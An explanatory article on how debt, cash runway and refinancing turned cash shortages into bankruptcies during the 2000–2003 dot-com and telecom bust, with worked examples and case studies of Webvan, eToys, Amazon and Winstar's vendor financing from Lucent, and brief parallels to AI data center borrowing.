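# Debt, Cash Runway and Bankruptcy in the Dot-com and Telecom Bust, and in AI Data Center Finance

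## How borrowing turns a cash shortage into a bankruptcy

Between 2000 and 2003, hundreds of internet and telecommunications companies collapsed in the dot-com and telecom bust. They had raised money during the share-price boom of the late 1990s and spent it on websites, warehouses, data centers and fiber-optic cable, mostly before they had the customers needed to cover the cost. When investors stopped supplying money in 2000, most of these companies were still spending more cash than they took in, and many ran out.

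What happened to a company that ran short of cash depended largely on how it had raised its money. A company that had sold shares could close, pay its suppliers what it had left and leave the shareholders with the loss. A company that had borrowed owed fixed sums on fixed dates whatever its sales were, and its lenders could push it into bankruptcy while the business still earned money. Builders of AI data centers have again begun to borrow on a large scale, and their lenders face the same risk that sales will not cover the fixed payments.

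### Burn rate and runway

A company's *burn rate* is the cash it consumes in a month or quarter beyond what it takes in. Its *runway* is how long its cash will last, given that burn rate and the debt payments falling due:

runway = cash ÷ (operating losses + capital spending + interest + principal due)

The amounts in the brackets are yearly (or monthly) rates. *Capital spending* is money spent on long-lived assets such as cables, buildings and chips, and *principal* is the sum borrowed, excluding interest. The usual measure of operating losses is *EBITDA* (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization), which is roughly the cash a business earns before paying lenders. Negative EBITDA is the operating loss in the formula, but if EBITDA is positive, it is subtracted from the total, making the runway longer.

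By the spring of 2001, some companies were disclosing very short runways. Teligent, which carried voice and data by radio, reported that it lacked the funds to operate through the end of that year, according to CNN Money's *Hanging up on CLECs* (2001). (CLECs were the new competitors of the local telephone companies.) *Financing of Publicly-Traded "New Economy" Firms in the United States* (Antoniewicz, 2001), a Federal Reserve Board paper, estimates that telecom service providers with weak credit ratings or none could, in the worst case, use up their remaining cash in about two quarters. That looks too gloomy for the group as a whole, because the paper also shows the group's liquid assets falling from $39.0 billion to $30.7 billion over the second half of 2000. At that pace, the rest would have lasted almost two years. But private investments that the paper does not count may have slowed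 the fall, and the total hides the companies that were nearly out of cash.

EBITDA can also mislead, because it leaves out interest and capital spending, which are both large for a company that builds a network with borrowed money. In 2001 analysts told Light Reading, a trade publication, that high EBITDA was a key strength of the phone company McLeodUSA, which had earned $60.8 million by that measure in 2000. McLeodUSA filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2002 (Morgenson, 2002, *Telecom, Tangled in Its Own Web*).

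### Two firms with the same network

Two hypothetical telecom companies each spend $1,000 million on a network and have $72 million left in the bank. Each expects EBITDA of $150 million a year but earns $60 million because customers arrive more slowly than planned. The companies differ only in how they raised their money. The debt-free firm raised all of it from shareholders, while the borrower raised $800 million from lenders at 12% interest and the rest from shareholders. The example ignores taxes and any further capital spending.

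| $ million | Debt-free firm | Borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Shareholders' money | 1,072 | 272 |
| Debt | 0 | 800 |
| EBITDA expected, per year | 150 | 150 |
| EBITDA earned, per year | 60 | 60 |
| Interest, per year | 0 | 96 |
| Change in cash, per year | +60 | −36 |
| Cash after 24 months | 192 | 0 |

The borrower's runway is 72 ÷ (96 − 60), or two years. The debt-free firm has no end to its runway at all.

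Borrowing looked sensible at first because it raised the return shareholders could expect. If EBITDA had met expectations, the borrower would have earned $54 million a year after interest, a return of about 20% on the shareholders' $272 million, compared with 14% for the debt-free firm. The use of borrowed money is called *leverage*, and analysts measure it by comparing debt with assets, equity (the shareholders' stake) or cash earnings. The borrower's debt was 5.3 times its expected EBITDA, but EBITDA fell so far short that the same debt was 13.3 times the actual figure.

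*Interest coverage*, which is EBITDA divided by interest due, should have been about 1.6 under the plan but was about 0.6. When coverage is below 1, a business cannot pay its interest from earnings, so it has to use its cash, sell something or find new money. This company needed EBITDA of $96 million to reach 1, so it could have missed its plan by a little over a third and still covered its interest.

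Suppose that after two years the network is worth $700 million. The debt-free firm also has $192 million of cash, so it is worth $892 million, and its owners have lost about 17% of what they put in. That is a poor investment, but nobody can force them to act. The borrower has the same network, no cash and $800 million of debt, so its owners have lost everything. If its lenders can sell the network for $700 million, they get back 87.5 cents on the dollar. A defaulted debt's *recovery rate* is what it is worth or repays, in cents per dollar owed. When every likely buyer is also short of money, the network can easily fetch only $200 million. The lenders then get 25 cents on the dollar, whereas the debt-free firm would not have to sell at that price.

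Equity funding does not by itself make a company safe. If both networks had *lost* $36 million a year before interest, the debt-free firm would also have run out of cash in 24 months, and the borrower in under seven months. Many internet companies with little debt failed this way, and they had few lenders to share the loss.

### Repayment dates, refinancing and covenants

The 24-month figure assumes that the company owes its lenders only interest during that time. If $200 million of the debt falls due in month 12, the company will have only $36 million in cash and be unable to pay, so its runway is 12 months. Spreading the repayment over the year in the formula gives a runway of under four months, which is also wrong because the company doesn't miss a payment until month 12. When large payments fall due on particular dates, runway has to be calculated month by month. Lenders also look at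 the *debt service coverage ratio*, which is the cash available for debt payments divided by the interest and principal due. With EBITDA of $60 million and debt payments of $296 million that year, the ratio is 60 ÷ 296, or about 0.2.

The borrower never meant to pay the $200 million out of earnings. Like most companies it counted on *refinancing*, repaying old debt with new borrowing, which works only while lenders are willing. Acharya, Davydenko and Strebulaev (2011), in *Cash Holdings and Credit Risk*, put the condition into a small model. In simplified notation, a company gets past a repayment date if

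c + y + τF ≥ B

where c is the cash it has kept, y the cash its business brings in before the date, F the later cash flow from its investments, τ the fraction of F that lenders will accept as collateral for a new loan, and B the debt falling due. For the borrower, c + y is 36 after interest and B is 200, so it needs new loans of $164 million. If τ drops to zero it defaults, however good the prospects of the network.

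As Acharya and colleagues point out, most earlier theories of default assumed that a company short of cash can always sell new shares as long as its share price is above zero, so it does not matter how much cash it holds. They found that it does matter. Companies with more liquid assets were less likely to default in the next quarter or so, but more likely to default over horizons of a year or more. Their explanation is that riskier companies save more because they may not be able to raise money later. A large cash balance is therefore reassuring about the next few months but a poor guide to the next few years.

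In 2000, lenders abruptly became less willing to lend to telecom companies. Many of these companies depended on *high-yield bonds*, which are rated below investment grade and pay more because default is more likely. According to Antoniewicz's figures, the extra yield that investors demanded on telecom high-yield bonds, compared with US Treasury bonds, reached 12 percentage points in November 2000, almost 7 points more than a year earlier. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) recorded a sharp slowdown in bond issues by telecom firms in the third quarter, with some of them turning to bank loans instead. The weaker US companies did not have that option, and in the second half of the year they seem to have repaid their banks more than they borrowed.

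A lender can also act before the borrower misses a payment. A *covenant* is a promise in a loan agreement, such as a limit on debt. If the borrower breaks it, the lender can stop lending or demand repayment. *What Are Corporate Bonds?*, an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), mentions covenants that require a company to maintain certain financial ratios. If the borrower had promised to keep its interest coverage above 1, it would have broken the promise at the first test, with most of its $72 million still in the bank, and the lenders could have demanded all $800 million at once. The SEC's *What Are High-yield Corporate Bonds?* warns that some companies include fewer covenants when demand for high-yield bonds is strong. A company with loose covenants can keep going for longer, but in the meantime it spends money that its lenders might have recovered.

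*Zero-coupon bonds* delay the problem because they pay no interest until they mature. In the SEC's example, an investor buys a bond for $800 and the company redeems it five years later for $1,000. Telecom companies had sold many bonds that began as zero-coupon bonds and later paid interest in cash, and Antoniewicz warned that a glut of them would start paying cash interest from 2003. If the borrower had raised its $800 million with bonds of this kind, at the same 12% and with no cash interest for five years, it would have gained cash in each of those years. At the end of the fifth year it would have owed about $1,410 million, with a yearly interest bill of $169 million from then on.

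Companies could also borrow by issuing *convertible bonds*, which holders may exchange for shares, or through *vendor financing*, in which a supplier provides loans or guarantees to help a customer pay for the supplier's own equipment. Neither helps much in a slump, because convertibles are attractive mainly while investors expect the share price to rise, and a supplier that has lost money on several customers is reluctant to lend to another.

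### What lenders can claim

When a company cannot pay everyone, what each lender recovers depends on the order of claims as well as the total owed. *Secured debt* carries a claim on specific assets, while *unsecured debt* is backed only by the borrower's general promise to pay. Suppose a company has $300 million of debt secured on its network and $500 million of unsecured debt. If the network sells for $700 million, the secured lenders are repaid in full and the unsecured lenders get 80 cents on the dollar. If it sells for $200 million, the secured lenders get 67 cents on the dollar and the unsecured lenders get nothing. Shareholders come last in either case. A company can also place an asset in a *special-purpose vehicle*, a separate legal entity that owns one project or asset and borrows against it. The vehicle's lenders then have first claim on that asset and often no claim on anything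 else the company owns.

Chapter 11 is the part of US bankruptcy law under which a company keeps operating while it reorganizes its debts or sells its assets. The U.S. Courts' guide *Chapter 11* explains the procedure. Filing a petition brings an automatic stay, which suspends creditors' efforts to collect debts or seize property. The existing management usually stays in charge and may borrow with the court's approval. The company generally proposes a plan, and creditors who would receive less than they are contractually owed vote on it. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested.

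A workable plan for the borrower is easy to find. Its network earns $60 million a year, which is too little to pay the $96 million of annual interest on $800 million of debt at 12%, but enough to pay the $48 million on $400 million. The lenders could exchange the other $400 million of debt for shares in the company, and its customers might not notice any change.

However, default itself destroys value. In *A Market-Based Study of the Cost of Default*, Davydenko, Strebulaev and Zhao (2011) used the market prices of shares and debt to estimate the average loss at 21.7% of the value of a defaulting company's assets. The loss was 14.7% where bondholders renegotiated and 30.5% where the company went bankrupt. A 30.5% loss on a network worth $700 million would reduce the lenders' recovery from 87.5 cents on the dollar to about 61, so 87.5 cents is best read as a ceiling.

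### Insolvency and illiquidity

A company is *insolvent* when its assets are worth less than its debts, and *illiquid* when it does not have the cash to pay what is due today. It can be one without the other. Six months in, with $54 million in the bank and a network worth $700 million, the borrower is insolvent but still pays every bill on time. If the network is worth the full $1,000 million when the $200 million falls due, the borrower's assets exceed its debts, but it is illiquid because it does not have the cash to make the payment.

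American law uses both ideas. The Bankruptcy Code's definition of insolvency for corporations, which Saavedra and Hopkins quote on a blog run by the law firm Weil, compares a company's debts with its property "at fair valuation". The U.S. Code (2023) applies a similar test in its rules for collecting debts to the federal government, but also presumes that a debtor is insolvent if it is generally not paying debts as they fall due. That seems a sensible shortcut, because a missed payment is easier to establish than a fair valuation, which people can dispute for years.

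The distinction affects whether a lender should refinance. To get past month 12, the borrower needs $164 million, which would bring its debt to $764 million. If the network is worth $1,000 million, it easily covers that debt, and refusing to lend bankrupts a company that could have repaid everyone. If it is worth $700 million, some creditors will lose money, and a new lender should lend only if it will be repaid before the others. This was hard to decide in 2001 because nobody really knew what a half-empty fiber network was worth.

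Guntin's model of corporate default allows for this. In the model, strong companies survive even if their creditors refuse to renew their loans, and weak ones default even if the creditors are willing. Between them is a group whose survival depends on what the creditors expect, since a lender who thinks the others will refuse has good reason to refuse too. The borrower in the example does not belong in this middle group on its current earnings, because it would go on losing about $32 million a year even with the $164 million in hand. To blame the bond market for most of the telecom failures, one would have to show that the companies were merely illiquid, meaning that their earnings would have covered their interest within some reasonable time.

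### Book value and market value

How leveraged a company looks depends on how its equity is valued, and people at the time disagreed about which measure to use. *Book value* is the figure in the accounts, roughly what shareholders have paid in, plus the profits the company has kept, less its losses. *Market value* is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. The borrower began with book equity of $272 million, so its debt was almost three times its equity. If investors had then bid its shares up to a total of $4,000 million, the same debt would have been 20% of the market value of its equity, and the company would have looked cautious. After a 90% fall in the share price, the debt would have been 200% of market value.

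The Economist's *Bond blues* (2001) describes a dispute over whether to measure a company's debt against the book value or the market value of its equity. Rating agencies used book value. John Lonski of Moody's argued that using market value would give companies a big incentive to borrow in order to buy back their own shares. A ratio based on market value also changes with the stock market. In the 1980s the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert published such ratios for high-yield borrowers, under the name Market Adjusted Debt, and a sharp rise in defaults followed. Defenders of market value replied that the share price is the best available estimate of what a company is worth, that the original cost of its equity is irrelevant, that accounts based on historical cost can hide many kinds of tricks, and that a company can sell new shares at roughly the going price.

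The choice could reverse the conclusion. For 50 admired American companies, The Economist reported, average leverage between 1982 and 1999 rose from 19% to 28% by book value and fell from 13% to 5% by market value. Antoniewicz's sample of 35 internet companies, which mergers had cut to 31 by the end of 2000, shows what happened when prices turned:

| | End of 1999 | End of 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | $11.8 billion | $13.2 billion |
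| Book equity | $26.1 billion | $28.0 billion |
| Market value of equity | $415 billion | $235 billion |
| Debt as a share of book equity | 45% | 47% |
| Debt as a share of market equity | 2.8% | 5.6% |

Leverage measured by market value doubled in a year, while debt rose by 12%. The sample includes both giants such as America Online and Yahoo and companies in serious difficulty, so even overall leverage of 5.6% doesn't show that every company was safe. One of the companies in difficulty was PSINet, an internet service provider with $3.6 billion of debt and $520 million of cash.

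The defenders' last argument was their strongest, but it failed because a company can raise money on its market value only while investors have confidence in it, and they lose that confidence at the same time that lenders refuse to refinance. While its shares were worth $4,000 million, the borrower could have met its $200 million repayment by selling new shares equal to 5% of those outstanding. None of the internet companies in Antoniewicz's sample sold shares to the public in the second half of 2000.

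Telecom companies could also lower their leverage by borrowing, because of how their shares were valued. The most popular method, Morgenson reported, was to value a company by the money it had put into its network, and brokers promoted shares as good value at four or five times that sum. At four times, a company that borrowed $100 million and spent it on cable might add $400 million to its market value, so its debt would fall relative to that value. After share prices dropped, many of these companies still owed all of the debt but had little equity value left.

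Book value also had a weakness, because it depends on how accurately the accounts value a company's assets. Many of the larger telecom companies held stakes in start-ups, and Antoniewicz warned that write-downs of those stakes could quickly raise the companies' ratios of debt to assets.

### The boom, 1996 to 2000

The legal starting point was the Telecommunications Act, which President Bill Clinton signed on February 8, 1996. It removed the barriers that had kept local, long-distance, cable television and wireless companies out of one another's markets. Wharton Magazine's *War of the Wires* reported analysts' predictions of about $1 trillion in annual telecom revenue by 2000. *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* (Couper, Hejkal and Wolman, 2003) dates the boom itself from 1997 and attributes it to combined changes in technology and regulation, which made market forecasts highly uncertain.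 The forecasts proved highly inaccurate.

Investors provided money on the strength of the forecasts. US telecom service providers without an investment-grade rating raised $4 billion in 1995 and $35 billion in 1999, according to Antoniewicz, and about $120 billion over the six years to 2000, roughly half of it in bonds. Their outstanding debt more than quadrupled, from $27 billion to $116 billion. The internet companies in the sample raised about $18 billion over the same six years. Although that sample is small and the figure excludes venture capital, the gap helps to explain why telecom companies account for so much of the debt that later went bad. Telecom companies also kept their access to the bond market for longer. New high-yield issues fell 49% in 2000, but nearly 70% of the deals still came from telecom companies, according to Euromoney's *Best US high yield market issuer Williams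 Communications*.

The Nasdaq Composite, the stock index most closely tied to technology companies, peaked on March 10, 2000. In the first half of that year, the weaker telecom companies raised money at an annual rate of $45 billion. In the second half, that rate fell to $2 billion, while their capital spending continued at an annual rate of $34 billion.

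## Internet retailers that ran out of cash, and how Amazon did not

Most internet companies depended on money from investors, so the fall in share prices that began in March 2000 threatened them. The toy retailer eToys went bankrupt in March 2001, owing about $150 million to bondholders. Webvan, an online grocer, closed four months later after spending more than $1 billion. Amazon survived, although it also lost money and had far more debt than either.

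### The Barron's estimates

On March 20, 2000, ten days after the Nasdaq's peak, the financial weekly Barron's published estimates of how long internet companies' cash would last. The article, Willoughby's *Burning Up*, drew on a study by Pegasus Research International, a firm that evaluated internet stocks. Pegasus took the cash that 207 companies held at the end of 1999 and assumed that their revenue and expenses would stay at fourth-quarter rates, which is the runway formula with a constant burn rate. On that assumption, 51 of them, about a quarter, would run out of cash within 12 months. Of all the companies surveyed, 74% had negative cash flow.

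Several companies, including VerticalNet and the business portal EarthWeb, immediately replied that Pegasus had ignored money they had raised since December. VerticalNet had just obtained $100 million from Microsoft. The companies had a point, although Willoughby had mentioned some of the new investments, including Microsoft's, and small investments added only a few months of cash. Pilot Network Services sold 6% of its shares for $15 million, enough for about ten months. The music seller CDNow disputed an estimate that it had less than one month of cash left by announcing that it had enough for at least six. The Register's *Dotcoms deny they are running out of cash* (2000) treated this defense as a joke.

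The estimates also pushed down share prices. CDNow's shares fell almost 17% on the day, and those of the health site drkoop.com nearly 16%, according to InternetNews' *Gloomy Internet Study Still Attracting Attention*. The declines made it harder for both companies to raise the money they needed.

| Company | Cash left, as estimated in March 2000 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| CDNow | Less than 1 month | Still trading in June 2000, while it looked for a merger |
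| Peapod (groceries) | About 1 month | Lost a promised $120 million, then found a new backer; still trading in July 2001 |
| drkoop.com | 3 months | Still trading in October 2000, after its revenue halved in one quarter |
| Amazon | 10 months, or 21 with its new bonds | Survived |
| eToys | 11 months | Raised $100 million in June 2000; went bankrupt in March 2001 |

Of these five, only eToys failed close to its estimated date, and that was partly luck, since it raised and spent another $100 million after the estimate. Pegasus was better at identifying companies that would soon need money than at predicting when they would fail. A company with three months of cash could use that time to find a buyer or an investor, and many did. The Dutch grocer Ahold rescued Peapod.

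When Barron's repeated the exercise in June, Willoughby's *Up In Smoke* reported that 66 of 227 cash-burning companies would run out within a year. The Register's *Dotcoms burn up cash less quickly* (2000) picked out the clothing discounter Bluefly, which had about three days of cash left on these figures but was still in business the following January. Amazon's estimate rose from 21 months to 35 without any new fundraising, largely because Pegasus now used the burn rate from the quarter after Christmas instead of the Christmas quarter.

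Olavsrud (2000) reported in *Internet Companies Rapidly Consuming Cash* that, by the autumn, 86 of 273 cash-burning companies had less than a year of cash left. In January 2001 Pegasus expected more than a third of 335 listed internet companies to run out by the end of that year. The proportions kept rising, though they are only roughly comparable because the samples differ. According to Reuters (2001), the 15 companies at the top of the January list should already have run out in the last quarter of 2000, but many had borrowed or found an investor.

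### Why share prices mattered so much

An internet company that was losing money could raise more cash by selling new shares or convertible bonds, but both depended on its share price. The investor Scott Sipprelle told Willoughby that the burn rate matters only "when the stock price comes unglued."

As eToys's share price fell, the company had to sell more shares to raise the same amount of cash, so its position could become hopeless even if its losses didn't grow. At its peak price of over $80, it could have raised $100 million by selling about 1.25 million new shares. At its March 2000 price of $11.75, it would have needed to sell 8.5 million. At its final price of 9 cents, it would have needed to sell more than 1.1 billion, about seven times as many as it had outstanding.

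Convertible bonds lost their appeal at the same time, because without the prospect of a rising share price they were just loans to companies with no earnings. Ravi Suria, head of convertibles research at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, told Willoughby in March that internet companies were beginning to lose access to this financing. Amazon and the online brokers E*Trade and Ameritrade had already had to offer unusually generous terms.

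Between January and mid-March 2000, 38 listed internet companies made further share offerings worth $16 billion, though part of that money went to insiders selling their own shares. From March 10 to mid-June, companies made only 23 such offerings, worth $6.4 billion, and six convertible issues, worth $1.7 billion. They withdrew or postponed another 14 share offerings. So the markets closed over several months, and a company that moved quickly in the spring could still raise money.

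Investors already considered burn rates before the crash. Demers and Lev (2000), in *A Rude Awakening*, compared the share prices of consumer internet companies with their sales, and found that companies that could sustain their burn rate for longer had higher valuations both before and after the crash. In 1999 investors also valued advertising and product development as if these were assets, but by the spring of 2000 they had stopped. Companies that had built up large marketing budgets while investors rewarded them for it now had to pay for those budgets out of a fixed amount of cash.

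### Webvan

Webvan planned a series of warehouses from which it would deliver groceries ordered online. It raised over $1.2 billion from shareholders, including $375 million from its initial public offering in November 1999, according to *Liquidating a Technology Company in Bankruptcy*. On the day of the offering, the stock market briefly valued Webvan at $8.7 billion (Edgecliffe-Johnson 2001, *US Online grocer crashes*).

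In 2000 Webvan and a rival, HomeGrocer, were both about to ask investors for more money. They merged because Wall Street made it clear that it would not support two online grocers, according to The Seattle Times' *Webvan* (2001). Together they would have $650 million in cash, which might be enough to reach profitability without raising more. By the end of the year $212 million was left. Over the next three months Webvan used $97 million of that and had sales of $77 million, ending the period with $115 million in cash.

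Webvan's management said in the spring of 2001 that the company needed just $25 million more. InternetNews' *Internet Grocer Seeks an Angel* reported that this sum was supposed to carry the company until its cash flow turned positive in the second half of 2002. But $140 million over five to seven quarters is $20 million to $28 million a quarter, so the plan required Webvan to cut its burn rate by more than 70% almost immediately. Its auditors had already expressed substantial doubt that it could continue as a going concern.

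The $25 million was far less than Webvan had already spent, but it was more than half the market value of the shares held by outside investors, which Webvan's *Form 10-K/A* puts at about $44.8 million in mid-March. No investor came forward. Webvan pulled out of Atlanta, Sacramento and Dallas, orders fell, and by June 30 it had between $38 million and $40 million left, according to CBS News. It stopped operating on July 9 and filed for Chapter 11 four days later. It still had enough cash for perhaps two more months, so closing then left some money for its creditors.

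Webvan owed $106 million when it filed for bankruptcy. By January 2002 the liquidation of its assets had raised only $25 million. If that was all the creditors had to share, they recovered at most 24 cents on the dollar, before bankruptcy costs. The unsecured creditors included George Shaheen, the former chief executive, to whom Webvan had promised $31,250 a month for life. In August 2001 the company said it expected to have nothing for shareholders (Liu, 2001, *WebVan*). On these figures, shareholders lost $1.2 billion and creditors about $81 million, so shareholders bore roughly 94% of the loss.

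### eToys

eToys also sold shares, but it borrowed as well. Its convertible notes, described in eToys' *Prospectus Supplement No. 2*, paid 6.25% interest and fell due in December 2004. They were *subordinated*, meaning that their holders stood behind any senior lenders in the order of claims.

The company lost $190 million in the year to March 2000. In June it raised $100 million by selling convertible preferred stock, which ranks ahead of common stock and can be exchanged for it. This was an expensive way to raise money, because by mid-December holders had converted $72.2 million of the preferred stock at an average of $2.01 a share, giving them 36 million new common shares, more than a fifth of the total.

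In October eToys forecast sales of $210 million to $240 million for the Christmas quarter. In December it cut the forecast almost in half and said it would run out of cash by March 31, 2001, instead of June 30, according to Raving Toy Maniac's *Christmas Not Looking Merry For eToys, Inc*. Sales came to $131.2 million and the operating loss to $74.5 million. Analysts at Goldman Sachs, which eToys had hired to look for a merger or a buyer, blamed a mismatch in its spending. The company had taken over its own warehousing and delivery in early 2000, and then could not afford enough marketing to bring in the orders needed to cover the cost, according to InternetNews' *eToys On the Ropes*.

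eToys found no rescuer. A committee of creditors, including Mattel, Hasbro and Lego, agreed to wait until the end of January to collect what the company owed them. On February 26 eToys said its shares were worthless, according to CNNfn's *EToys files for bankruptcy* (2001), and on March 7 it closed its website and filed for Chapter 11.

In the filing, eToys listed assets of $416.9 million and debts of $285 million as of December 31, as reported in Deseret News' *Internet toy retailer eToys files for bankruptcy, closes Web site*. On paper it had been comfortably solvent ten weeks earlier. But it had since spent cash and sold toys at discounts of up to 75%, and much of the rest was worth little without a working business. Its subsidiary BabyCenter went to Johnson & Johnson for $10 million and its website to the toy chain KB for about $3.35 million. By August 2002 it had some $42 million to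 distribute, and Wolverton (2002) reported how it proposed to divide the money:

| Claim | Amount owed ($ million) | Proposed payment ($ million) | Cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority claims, such as taxes and secured debts | 16.5 | 16.5 | 100 |
| Senior unsecured lenders | 11.9 | 9.2 | 77 |
| Other unsecured creditors | 85.5 | 8.9 | 10.4 |
| Noteholders | 152.5 | 7.9 | 5.2 |

Subordination seems to explain why the noteholders did worst. If all the unsecured creditors had shared equally, each would have received 10.4 cents on the dollar, and the noteholders would have received about $15.9 million. They received $8 million less than that, and almost exactly that amount went to the senior lenders on top of their equal share. Subordination did not change what the other unsecured creditors received.

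The notes did not cause the bankruptcy. A year's interest on them was less than $10 million, and eToys lost that much in under two weeks during its last Christmas quarter. No principal was due for almost four years. If anything, borrowing had kept the company open longer and passed part of the eventual loss to bondholders. Under the plan, creditors would lose about $224 million. Shareholders would probably get nothing for shares that had a market value of roughly $1.4 billion in March 2000. They had not paid in all of that amount, but they still bore most of the loss.

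### Amazon's bonds and Suria's criticism

Amazon borrowed much more. In January 1999 it sold $1.25 billion of convertible bonds, paying 4.75% and due in 2009. On February 11, 2000, a month before the Nasdaq's peak, Amazon (2000) announced that it had priced a second issue of €690 million (then about $690 million), paying 6⅞% and due in 2010. The second issue extended its estimated runway from 10 months to 21.

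In June 2000 Suria published a 28-page report that advised investors to avoid these bonds, calling Amazon's credit "extremely weak and deteriorating." Over 13 quarters, the company had raised $2.8 billion from investors and taken in $2.9 billion in revenue, or 95 cents raised for every dollar of revenue. Amazon's shares fell 19% that day, and its 2009 bonds dropped from 75 to 58 cents on the dollar (Richtmyer, 2000, *Street eyes Amazon's credit*). Marie Menendez of the rating agency Moody's said Amazon had raised so much of its early money through debt that its lenders were taking the kind of risk that shareholders usually take.

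Amazon's spokesman Bill Curry called the report "pure hogwash." He said the company had over $1 billion in the bank and expected its operations to generate cash over the rest of the year. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, gave the same answer and complained that Suria had predicted the money would be gone by about December, according to E-Commerce Times' *Angry Bezos Blasts Analyst Report*. Suria says he warned in the June report of trouble in the first half of 2001.

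Amazon pointed to its cash, but Suria, Tung and Kim (2001) argued in *Revisiting Amazon's Liquidity Issues* that the relevant measure was *working capital*, which is current assets (mainly cash and inventory) minus the bills due within a year. An online retailer collects from customers at once but pays suppliers weeks later, so at the end of December it holds a lot of cash that will soon go to suppliers. Amazon had $1,101 million in cash and securities at the end of 2000, more than in March, but its working capital had fallen from $704 million to $386 million.

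Against that $386 million, Suria and colleagues set the cash they expected Amazon to need in 2001:

- $140 million for operating losses
- $130 million for interest
- $120 million for capital spending
- $50 million for restructuring

The total was $440 million. They then argued that suppliers would demand faster payment as working capital approached zero, and that Amazon had no bank credit line to fall back on. They forecast that cash and securities would drop to $125 million by the end of 2001. Only about $425 million of the drop would come from losses, interest and investment. The other $550 million would come mostly from paying suppliers and other bills sooner and holding more inventory.

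This second step was the weaker part of the argument, because it depended on what suppliers would believe. Amazon resembled the middle group in Guntin's model, whose survival depends on creditors' expectations, so a prominent warning of a supplier squeeze could have helped cause one. Still, a squeeze was possible even with $1.1 billion in the bank.

| 2001 | Forecast by Suria and colleagues | Actual |
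|---|---|---|
| Sales | $3.40 billion | $3.12 billion |
| Operating loss before special charges | $201 million | $45 million |
| Cash and securities at year-end | $125 million | About $1 billion |

Amazon sold less than analysts expected but still lost far less money, so growth does not explain its survival. In Amazon's *2001 Annual Report*, Bezos said the company had spent just under two years almost exclusively on lowering costs. It laid off staff, closed a distribution center in Georgia and reduced the inventory it held for each dollar of sales. Operating income from books, music and video more than doubled, from $71.4 million to $156.7 million, while sales of those products fell slightly, according to Publishers Weekly's *Book Group Posts Solid Sales Gains at Amazon* (2002). Amazon also let other sellers use its site, and by the last quarter of 2001 they accounted for about 15% of its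 US orders.

Suria and colleagues had listed developments that would prove them wrong, starting with an end to Amazon's cash operating losses in 2001. This roughly happened, because Amazon's $45 million operating loss that year was smaller than the $60 million of depreciation they had allowed for. Free cash flow, which Amazon (2003) measured after interest and capital spending, rose from minus $170 million in 2001 to $135 million in 2002.

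### How much was timing

Without the euro bonds, Amazon would have ended 2000 with about $410 million. Retailers pay for their Christmas stock in the first quarter, and Suria and colleagues expected Amazon's cash to fall by $486 million in that quarter of 2001. Even if Amazon had not owed the $47 million of yearly interest on the euro bonds, a fall of about that size would have used up all its cash by about the end of March. With less cash, Amazon might have cut costs sooner, but it probably could not have raised the money later, because by June 2000 its 2009 bonds yielded 13%. Selling the euro bonds in February rather than in the summer may well have saved the company.

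The repayment dates also helped. None of Amazon's main debts fell due before 2008, so it had over $2 billion of debt but did not need to refinance during the years when lenders were unwilling. Convertible bonds also usually have weak covenants, so its bondholders had little power to intervene as long as it paid the interest.

Money and time were not enough by themselves, however. Webvan had $650 million after its merger and used up most of it within a year. The retailers' operating losses, as a share of sales in the Christmas quarter, show a large difference between Amazon and eToys:

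| | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | 6% |
| eToys | 59% | 57% |

Bezos (2001), in *Jeff Bezos' 2000 letter to shareholders*, gave an explanation that fits these figures. He argued that online selling has high fixed costs, which a medium-sized company selling one kind of product struggles to cover. He was discussing Pets.com and the furniture seller living.com, two failed companies in which Amazon had lost money, and he had an obvious interest in presenting Amazon's size as an advantage. He conceded that both might have reached the necessary scale with a long enough runway, but maintained that investing more of Amazon's money would have been a bigger mistake.

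The same doubt applies to eToys. At the rate it lost money in the year to March 2000, another $690 million would have kept it open for more than three years. But its losses were barely shrinking relative to its sales, so it would most likely have gone bankrupt later, after losing more money. Still, many bond investors also considered Amazon a poor risk in mid-2000, and it changed their minds in less than two years.

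## Winstar and Lucent, or loans from the equipment supplier

Amazon and eToys borrowed from investors, but some telecom companies came to depend on loans from their equipment makers, known as vendor financing, as other lenders withdrew. Winstar Communications, which sold phone and internet service to businesses, had a $2 billion credit line from Lucent, an equipment maker that had once been part of AT&T. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, less than three weeks after Lucent failed to make a $62 million payment.

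### How a supplier's loan works

Suppose a supplier makes equipment for $70 million, sells it for $100 million and lends the customer the whole price. The supplier immediately reports $100 million of revenue and $30 million of profit, although it has spent $70 million and received no cash. Until the loan is repaid, it bears the risk that the customer won't repay. The table leaves out interest.

| $ million | At the sale | Later, if the customer repays | Later, if the customer defaults and the loan recovers 25 cents on the dollar |
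|---|---|---|---|
| Reported profit | +30 | 0 | −75 |
| Cash | −70 | +100 | +25 |
| Total cash to date | −70 | +30 | −45 |

A supplier can therefore afford to make loans that a bank would refuse. A bank that lends $100 million for a year at 12% gains $12 million if the borrower repays and loses $75 million if it defaults, so it breaks even at a default risk of about 14%. The supplier gains $30 million if the borrower repays and loses $45 million if it defaults, so it breaks even at a default risk of 40%. The supplier's figures assume the customer would not have bought the equipment without the loan.

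But this calculation treats each loan separately, and a supplier's customers tend to run short of money together because they depend on the same investors. The supplier's old loans then lose value while its new orders fall. If it cuts lending to protect its own finances, more customers default and its sales fall further. Other support, such as the guarantees and purchase commitments that Broadcom and Nvidia have given in AI data center deals, carries a similar risk.

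A supplier can avoid a loss if someone else takes over the loan in time. In *Shubert v. Lucent Technologies Inc. (In Re Winstar Communications, Inc.)*, the later lawsuit between the two companies, bankruptcy judge Rosenthal (2005) found that Lucent expected Winstar to repay it by borrowing from other lenders or selling shares, so Lucent was relying on refinancing as much as Winstar was.

### Winstar's network and its debts

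Winstar reached its customers by radio. It put an antenna 10 to 12 inches across on the roof of a customer's building and beamed the traffic to a nearby hub, from which fiber carried it to a switching center and then across the country. Winstar's *Annual Report* (2000) argued that this cost much less than laying fiber to every building, and that the company could add buildings as customers signed up. But Winstar needed the hubs, switches and 16,000 miles of long-distance routes in place first. It already operated in 60 US markets and planned to enter 50 more abroad by the end of 2004.

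Winstar's sales grew from $445.6 million in 1999 to $759.3 million in 2000. According to its *Notification of Late Filing*, the net loss for 2000 was $870.2 million, but its EBITDA loss in the last quarter had narrowed to $19.9 million, from about $62 million a year earlier. The business was getting close to covering its operating costs but was still far from covering its interest.

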